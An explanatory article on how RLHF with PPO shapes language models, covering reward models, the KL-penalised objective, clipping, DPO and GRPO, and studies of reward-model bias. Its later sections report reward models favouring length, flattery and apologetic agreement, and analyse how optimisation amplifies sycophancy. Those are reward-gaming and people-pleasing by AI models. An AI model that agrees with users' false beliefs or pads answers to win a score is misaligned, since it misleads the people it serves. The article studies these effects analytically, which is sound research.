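# How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a language model: what analysis of the reward and the policy shows

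## How does RLHF with PPO work, and what does its objective aim at?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after the text so far. Pretraining on a huge body of text makes it good at continuing text, but a plausible continuation of a question is often a poor answer to it. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which one they pick, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get high scores from the second network.

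The method drew wide attention through work on summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT. Labelers preferred its largest version to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it was common knowledge when ChatGPT appeared that OpenAI had used a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the reinforcement learning step, and many early efforts elsewhere started from the same algorithm.

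### A post, some summaries and a score

The RLHF pipeline has three stages, which can all be followed using one Reddit post. The post is an example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which openly reproduces OpenAI's summarisation work with Pythia, a family of freely available models. The writer of the post is 22 and recently moved in with a girlfriend of five years. The writer has developed feelings for a friend, the girlfriend has got the truth out of the writer, and the writer asks how to make the feelings go away. The prompt ends in "TL;DR:", Reddit's usual marker for a short summary.

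The pretrained one-billion-parameter model repeats the title and then tells the writer, over and over, what sort of relationship they are in. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage, trains the model on 116,722 posts and the summaries their authors wrote, again by next-token prediction. After SFT, the model writes a single sentence about having feelings for a friend and being unable to get rid of them. This is a real summary, but it leaves out the girlfriend.

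SFT has a limit that more data of the same kind may not remove. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation raises the probability of every human example, including the poor ones, and that the training loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

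In the second stage, labelers compare responses. For summarization, they read a post and choose the better of two summaries; OpenAI released 64,832 of these choices. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

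What connects that number to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_w is the response the labeler preferred and y_l the other one. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.1 gives 75%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler actually made:

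$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

For the post about the girlfriend, Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scores the SFT summary at −3.42 and the human one at −1.66. The gap of 1.76 corresponds to a predicted 85% chance that a labeler prefers the human summary. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss on that pair is 0.16. If the labeler picks the SFT summary instead, the loss is 1.92 and training pulls the two scores closer together.

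The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score for a prompt would not change it. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine a zero point, and both OpenAI teams set one by hand, shifting the scores so that human-written examples average zero. A reward of 2 is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt, and only to the extent that the reward model is accurate. On held-out comparisons, the 6.9-billion-parameter model agreed with the labelers 69% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent labels, since Stiennon and colleagues found that even researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs. Systematic errors in what the reward model has learned to score highly also contribute.

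### The penalised reward

In the third stage the language model writes summaries of its own and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for this: the language model is now the policy, a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt, and training changes its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A frozen copy of the SFT model stays alongside as the reference model. The reward that the policy is to maximise combines the score with a charge for moving away from that copy:

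$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference, which measures how far apart the two distributions are, in nats. This average is never negative, although the logarithm can be for a single response. The KL coefficient β sets how much each nat of divergence reduces the reward. At a β of 0.05, twenty nats reduce it by one point. Huang and colleagues used this value. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also used it in its main runs, but lowered it to 0.0325 for a larger, 70-billion-parameter reward model.

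Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted to some extent. The objective for InstructGPT's final models also included a term that rewarded next-token prediction on pretraining text, because PPO alone had worsened results on public language benchmarks.

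The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the penalty can be split into one term per token. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, a token whose probability rises from 0.1 under the reference model to 0.4 under the policy adds 0.05 × log 4, or about 0.07, to the penalty. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference model did gets a small bonus instead. The reward model's score is added only at the last token.

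### Which token earned the reward?

After PPO, the one-billion-parameter model's summary of the post opens with "Been with GF for 5 years", then mentions the new feelings and ends by saying that the writer is completely lost. It scores 2.87, more than six points above the SFT sentence. Presumably the opening phrase raised the score a good deal and some later words didn't raise it at all, but the score is one number for the whole text, so it doesn't show how much each word contributed.

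PPO deals with this by using another network, the value function V, which takes the post and the tokens so far and predicts the total reward still to come, penalties included. Stiennon and colleagues started it from the reward model's weights and kept its parameters separate from the policy's, because early value updates would otherwise have damaged the pretrained policy. The policy, reference model, reward model and value function are four large networks that must run at once. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason why PPO is hard to scale.

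The value function turns one late score into a signal for each token. If s_t stands for the text before token t, and r_t for the reward at that token, the surprise at token t is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the prediction is 1.00 before the policy writes "GF" and 1.57 afterwards, and the token incurs a penalty of 0.07. The surprise is then −0.07 + 1.57 − 1.00 = +0.50, meaning that, counting the penalty, the predicted outcome is half a point better than it was before the token.

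PPO uses the advantage of each token, which generalised advantage estimation calculates by adding up this surprise and the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per step. With λ = 0, the estimate relies entirely on the value function's next prediction, so it has little noise but is wrong wherever the value function is wrong. With λ = 1, it is the reward that followed minus the prediction, which is unbiased but noisy because a token's credit then depends on everything the policy wrote after it. Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.95, so a surprise thirty tokens later, about the length of a summary, counts at roughly a fifth of its size.

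### The clip

PPO is a policy gradient method. A plain policy gradient method adjusts the weights slightly so that tokens with positive advantage become more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, then discards the batch and samples a new one. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so PPO reuses each batch several times. In Huang and colleagues' setup, the policy generated 512 summaries, took four update steps on them, and repeated this with new batches until it had generated a million summaries in total.

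After the first of those four steps, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the summaries. PPO keeps track of the difference with a ratio for each token, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Multiplying the advantage by this ratio corrects for the mismatch, but an optimiser free to maximise the product would drive the ratio as far as it could on the strength of one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put a stop to that with a clipped objective:

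$$J = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest edge. With ε = 0.2, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The effect depends on the sign of the advantage, as the four cases outside the band show.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
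|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 (clipped) | none |
| 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 (unclipped) | lowers the token's probability |
| 0.7 | +0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 (unclipped) | raises the token's probability |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 (clipped) | none |

A ratio of 1.3 means that a token has become 30% more likely since the policy sampled it. If its advantage is +0.5, the minimum is the clipped value, 0.60. This value stays constant under small changes in the weights, so its gradient is zero and the token gets no further push. Its probability has already moved in the right direction, and further than one batch of evidence justifies. If the advantage is −0.5, the minimum is the unclipped value, −0.65, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the probability down. This token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, perhaps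 because updates for other tokens act on the same weights, and there is no reason to block a correction. Schulman and colleagues describe the result as a pessimistic bound, because it ignores a change in the ratio that would raise the objective but counts one that would lower it.

The evidence for the clip came from seven simulated robot control tasks, since the paper predates RLHF on large language models. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with neither clip nor penalty averaged −0.39.

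The clip and the KL penalty compare the policy with different models. The clip uses the version of the policy that generated the latest batch, which changes with every batch, while the penalty uses the SFT model, which stays fixed throughout. Small changes can therefore accumulate despite the clip. For example, a token whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of twenty batches ends up 38 times as likely as before. The policy can also move outside the clip's band within a batch, because the clip only removes the incentive to leave it. The penalised reward determines what the whole run optimises for.

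### Where the objective points

That destination can be written down exactly. For a given prompt, the policy is to maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Leaving the prompt out of the notation:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The trick is to write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β), so that it can go inside the logarithm:

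$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution. It only fails to sum to one, and dividing by its sum Z repairs that:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In terms of this new distribution, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

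The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β.

Suppose there are only three possible summaries of a post, A, B and C. The SFT model writes A most of the time, and the reward model gives C the highest score.

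| | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Summary B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Summary C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

For β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. Expected reward rises from 0.5 under the reference model to 1.06, at a KL divergence of about 0.30 nats. For β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large. Expected reward rises to 1.94 and the divergence to about 2.0 nats, close to the 2.3 nats for a model that always writes C.

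At β = 1, the optimal policy's most likely summary is B, even though the reward model rates C higher, because the optimum is a compromise between what scored well and what the SFT model already tended to write. Always writing C would be worse than leaving the SFT model unchanged, since its reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.3 comes to −0.3, while the SFT model scores 0.5. At β = 0.25, always writing C scores 1.42 and the optimum scores 1.44, so the objective barely favors a policy with a little variety over one with none. This arithmetic can't settle how much variety real models lose or which stage of training causes the loss.

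Under the optimal policy, a reward difference of d between two responses multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by exp(d/β), relative to the SFT model. At β = 1, one point of reward multiplies the odds by 2.7. At 0.05, the value in Huang and colleagues' runs, it multiplies them by e²⁰, about 485 million. At that setting, the penalty mainly affects how the optimal policy chooses between responses with nearly equal rewards. Two of their one-billion-parameter runs drifted 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model and did better on the objective than the others, reaching higher penalised reward, but a GPT-3.5 judge mostly rejected their summaries.

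### Training as an update on evidence

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, a prior times a likelihood, divided by a normalising constant. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference model as the prior over responses, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. The penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence from π*, so maximising it amounts to variational inference, the standard technique of fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior that can't be computed directly.

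Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal distribution, so the three summaries' rewards of 0, 1 and 2 can become −2, −1 and 0. At β = 1, the exponentials of these rewards are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can be treated as the probabilities that A, B and C are acceptable. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each summary, given that it is acceptable, as 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the same as before. Drawing summaries from the SFT model and keeping each with its acceptance probability would produce this distribution without any training. About 29 draws in 100 would be kept.

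Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that the penalty is central to the method. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even with a perfect reward model and unlimited exploration. They add that other methods that fit a target distribution perform about as well, though they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, while maximising reward without the penalty degrades the text. They therefore attribute RLHF's success to fitting a distribution rather than to maximising reward.

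The first half of that argument is a theorem. The second half is weaker, partly because at small β the posterior is itself close to a single point, so calling it a posterior does not restore the variety. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their Bayesian account leaves at least one regularity unexplained: in earlier RLHF experiments at Anthropic, reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence over a run.

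### Why a run stops short of the optimum

The formula for the optimal policy is hard to use directly because it contains Z, a sum over every possible response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. PPO avoids computing Z by improving the policy step by step from sampled responses, but several things can keep it from reaching the optimum.

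Korbak and colleagues observe that the posterior may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can produce. PPO also learns only from responses the policy writes. For example, if the SFT model would produce a certain summary once in a billion tries, and that summary scores two points above everything else, the optimum at β = 0.05 gives it nearly all the probability. But a million samples from the SFT model would almost certainly not contain it, and the policy can reach it only if rewards for similar, more common summaries happen to make it more likely. Noise in the advantages and error in the value function can also keep the policy from the optimum, as can a learning rate that falls towards zero on a fixed schedule.

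Many runs also stop early, when the KL divergence reaches some threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the equivalence with Bayesian inference holds under early stopping or under PPO's built-in restraint on each update. Stopping early keeps the policy near its starting point, but where the policy ends up depends on the path training took, so it may not be the optimum for any larger β.

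Korbak and colleagues distinguish between flaws that come from a wrong target and flaws that come from failing to approximate the target. Better optimisation would help if the optimiser fell short, but if the reward model overrates some habit, a better optimiser will produce more of it. Researchers can't tell which kind of flaw they have from the finished model's outputs alone, which is why much of the analysis of RLHF covers the reward model, the reference model and the intermediate checkpoints.

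### The alternatives to PPO

Best-of-n samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, without training the policy. From the three summaries above, best-of-4 would return A, B and C with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. Researchers often compare other methods against it because it selects for high reward without the complications of training.

To derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues solve the closed-form optimum for the reward. The result is β times the log ratio of optimal to reference probability, plus a term in Z that is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so the Z term cancels, and one can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling during training. For the three summaries at β = 1, the log ratios are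 −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards shifted by a constant, as the formula predicts.

In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimum, but the trained models differ. Huang and colleagues trained DPO's implicit reward and an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons in the same order, and the implicit reward predicted held-out human choices less accurately at all three model sizes. DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, while PPO trains on new responses from the current model.

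Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clip and drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets this normalised score as its advantage. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1.2, 0 and +1.2.

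Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with the result of a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. It does not require a particular reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Where PPO is still in use

PPO is no longer the default for reinforcement learning on language models in general. In *Lecture 3* of a course on the subject, Lambert calls GRPO the "go-to" algorithm, though a comparison in the same lecture still lists PPO as popular for general RLHF and GRPO for reasoning and verifiable rewards. DPO has taken over learning from a fixed set of comparisons, and by March 2025 there was enough work on it for *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) to review.

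PPO has kept its place better within RLHF proper. Liu and colleagues still describe it in 2026 as one of the most widely adopted methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) proposed a new algorithm for training against a learned reward and used PPO as the baseline, on the same Reddit summaries that OpenAI had used five years before. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise sets out to replace PPO's clipping. These papers are evidence about published research, and weaker evidence about what companies run on their own models.

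Whether a finding about PPO applies to other methods depends on which part of PPO produced it. A fault in the reward model can affect any method that optimises against such a model, including best-of-n and GRPO with a learned reward. An effect of the clip might well recur in GRPO. Results about credit for individual tokens are much less likely to carry over, because only PPO has the value function that assigns this credit, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

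RLVR differs most from this objective. Lambert reports that many reasoning setups reduce or remove the KL penalty because a check for correct answers leaves less to exploit than a learned score does. Without the penalty, the closed-form optimum no longer applies, and more than one policy can be optimal. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, a policy that always gives the same correct answer is as good as one that spreads its probability over a hundred correct answers. Which one results depends on the starting model and the course of training.

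## What does the reward model reward, and which of its biases reach the policy?

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't show whether its errors follow a pattern. Random errors mostly add noise to training, but the policy can learn a consistent bias, such as overrating long answers. Researchers therefore examine reward models directly, then check which of their biases appear in a trained policy.

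### Every possible one-word answer

A reward model can score any text as a response, so researchers can test every possible one-token response. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. That meant about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Most of these tokens make no sense as answers, because the vocabularies include word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code.

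Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens quite differently. The one built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest, whereas the bottom of the Llama model's ranking was mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues attribute these differences to training goals, harmlessness for the Gemma model and helpfulness for the Llama model. This is a guess, because developers document their training data poorly. The Llama model's second-lowest token was "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear mostly in responses that labelers rejected, so the model gives the names themselves low scores.

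All ten rankings correlated positively with one another. Models close together on the leaderboard had the most similar rankings. Rankings were also slightly more similar when models shared a base model, which suggests that some of a reward model's preferences come from pretraining.

In every model, most tokens also scored low and a few scored far above the rest. More positive words scored higher, and in eight of the ten models this relationship was steeper among positive words than among negative ones. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and the relationship was on average steeper among negative words, though only five models showed this. So the scores tend to separate suitable answers more finely than unsuitable ones. Labelers usually pick the better response, never the worse one, and Christian and colleagues worry that this leaves reward models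 poor at telling harmful responses apart. "Depends" and "impossible" scored well on both prompts, so the best and worst answers weren't simple opposites.

Christian and colleagues also report that common words score higher than rare ones, and compare this to the human tendency to like what is familiar. The evidence is mixed. The effect was significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are also more common in English, and after they controlled for sentiment, the counts were two, five and eight.

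The human baseline came from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. Their 1.8 million choices give a ranking of about 7,500 topics. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with each other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the average model rank was 6,591st. The visitors were not a representative sample and they saw pictures, but those differences probably don't explain a gap of over 6,000 places on their own.

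### Splitting the score into features

A ranking shows which answers score well, but not which property of the text earned the score. For that, researchers look at a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer on the way to its output. A single activation usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations in a more readable form. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

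$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. A person or a language model can name that thing by reading the passages that activate the feature most.

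Researchers trained such autoencoders on six layers of an open seven-billion-parameter reward model. They estimated which features mattered most to the score, then deleted the top candidates one at a time and measured how the score changed. One feature responded to "I don't know", and deleting it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. In a test where "I don't know" was the intended reply, that reply scored below an irrelevant remark that Paris is the capital of France. Web addresses also lowered the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised it, and so did telling the user "you're right, I'm wrong", even on plain factual questions. Deleting the relevant features reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. The search covered only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score gaps, so it could easily have missed features that matter in other comparisons.

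Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the features part of the reward model itself, in a design they call SARM. They cut an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model off at half its depth and passed the activations at the response's last token through a sparse autoencoder. The score is then a weighted sum of the features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

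The reward model has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any response, so each score can be broken down into the contributions of its active features. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, good responses to safety prompts scored higher and other scores barely changed.

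This intervention shows that the feature contributes to the score, but the descriptions of the features are less certain. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activate each feature. The feature it linked to ethical considerations also responds to a routine closing line inviting further questions, and one it described as derogatory responds to a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against the reward model in their main experiments.

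Some of these features may come directly from the comparisons. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies sparse autoencoders to the responses in six RLHF datasets and finds that 5 to 10 concepts, such as a response having several paragraphs with headers, account for much of the preference signal. A later version, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, covers seven datasets and again finds a small number of readable features. If a few such features predict most choices, a reward model can become fairly accurate without evaluating whether an answer is right.

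### From one word to a whole response

The one-token rankings give the most complete picture available of a reward model, but they probably predict little about the details of what a policy learns. PPO trains the policy only on responses that the policy itself writes, so a high score for "sonder" has little effect on a policy that almost never gives that answer. Christian and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models' likely responses to the same prompt were mostly common tokens such as "The" and "A".

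Reward models are also trained on whole responses, often a hundred tokens or more, so a single token is an unusual input for them. Christian and colleagues examined longer replies with a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Some of the one-token patterns also appeared in these replies. Code fragments scored low for both "best" and "worst", and replies that called the question subjective scored high for both. But many of the top results were ungrammatical. One that begins "Ultimate answer & undervalued" scored 9.68, though a policy under a KL penalty is unlikely to produce it.

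SARM provides some indirect evidence that a response's quality depends on more than its individual words. Zhang and colleagues trained one autoencoder on activations from individual tokens and another only on activations from the ends of sequences, which can reflect everything before them. The second gave a slightly better reward model, scoring 73.6 against 71.5 on a benchmark.

One-token scores are more useful for comparing reward models and for suggesting what to test. For instance, a policy might learn to avoid mentioning minority groups because they receive low scores. Testing this would require training policies against several of these reward models and comparing their responses, which Christian and colleagues did not do. They say it is unclear how the biases interact with the KL penalty. A one-token test also can't detect a length bias, since all the candidates are equally long.

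### How much of the improvement is length?

Responses usually get longer during RLHF, and researchers had tended to treat this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the improvement from RLHF depends on length. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues in which a model was instructed to write both a better and a worse response.

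To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, they sorted the outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards of PPO and SFT outputs within each bucket. Outputs in the same bucket have nearly the same length, so length can't explain an improvement in reward between them. Dividing the average of these improvements by the total gain in reward gives the share of the gain that length doesn't explain.

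| Comparisons | Mean tokens, SFT to PPO | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable because few SFT outputs were as long as the PPO outputs, so the two sets barely overlapped within the length buckets. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, which kept the policy closer to the SFT model, gave shares of 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Length therefore still explained most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain less by writing more.

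Longer answers may also be better answers, in which case rewarding length would be partly justified. So Singhal and colleagues ran PPO again without the learned reward model, using only a token count:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. Regardless of content, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of 0.64, one of 156 gets 1, and one of 230 gets 0.53. A further comparison uses the longest of eight responses sampled from the SFT model. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model and the mean length of its responses in tokens.

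| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, the learned reward model was hardly better than counting tokens. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have favored long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while PPO on length alone won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more description. The results without the penalty fit this, at least on WebGPT and RLCD.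 PPO evidently changed more than length, but the judges could detect little contribution from the learned reward to those other changes.

### What shortened the answers

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop the growth, first by changing PPO and then by changing how they trained the reward model. The win rates in the next table are against standard PPO, so 50% means no difference.

| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
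|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient tripled | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Reward scores rescaled | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Long outputs left out of updates | 48% (127) | training failed | training failed |
| Penalty on length | training failed | training failed | 44% (72) |
| Comparisons balanced by length | no result | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Mismatched answers added | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
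| Only low-confidence comparisons | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |

Changes to PPO usually made the answers shorter than standard PPO's, but never as short as the SFT model's, and the judges never rated them better. Changes to the reward model's training data sometimes worked better. Balancing the data means removing comparisons until the longer response wins as often as it loses at each difference in length. On Stack, balancing made the answers shorter than the SFT model's 203 tokens, and they also beat standard PPO's. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, close to guessing. On RLCD, its scores still followed length closely.

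Singhal and colleagues added training comparisons in which a response that labelers had rejected is preferred to an answer to a different question, so the reward has to depend on whether a response is relevant. This was the only remedy they tested that weakened the link between reward and length on all three datasets without making the reward model less accurate.

The comparisons favor longer responses only slightly. Always choosing the longer response would match the label 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight responses to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked each comparison through the reward model's training and found that the scores of the two responses stayed close for most comparisons. When the scores were far apart, the longer response usually had the higher one, and this was also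 true of the comparisons the model got wrong by a wide margin. The model had apparently learned to score longer responses higher and learned little from the harder comparisons, which turned a slight preference for length in the labels into a strong one in the scores.

Christian and colleagues, reviewing later work, mention promising results from a product of experts, a way of combining several models, and note that other researchers have measured further biases towards style. They also repeat that balancing the data often isn't enough. The exact shares in these experiments come from small models and reward models from 2023, and could be quite different for larger models.

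### When optimisation enlarges a bias

The length bias clearly reached the policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimisation makes sycophancy more common than it was in the SFT model. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed, but the mathematics applies to any property that a response either has or lacks.

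Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the SFT model's responses agree with it. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Let m_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m_correct the average over the responses that correct the user. The new share of agreeing responses is

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_{\text{agree}}}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

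This is larger than p exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. For example, suppose the SFT model agrees in 30% of its responses. In case A, every agreeing response scores 1 and every correction scores 0. In case B, every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 4.

| KL coefficient β | Agreement in case A | Agreement in case B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 30% | 30% |
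| 10 | 32% | 29% |
| 1 | 54% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 99.99% |

Case A behaves as expected. In case B, agreeing responses average 0.4 points, less than corrections do, and agreement becomes slightly rarer at a β of 10. At a β of 1, agreement becomes much more common, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few responses that score 4. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar example with the roles swapped, in which rare, excellent corrections reverse an increase in sycophancy. So average scores predict the direction of the change when optimisation is weak, but the highest-scoring responses determine it when optimisation is strong. Best-of-n follows a similar rule, with weights that depend on each response's rank among the SFT model's responses.

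Shapira and colleagues add that a model which is confident of the facts changes very little, since the change is proportional to p(1 − p). But the change can still be large when β is small. If the SFT model agrees in 1% of its responses, the scores in case A raise that to 3% when β is 1 and to 36% when β is 0.25.

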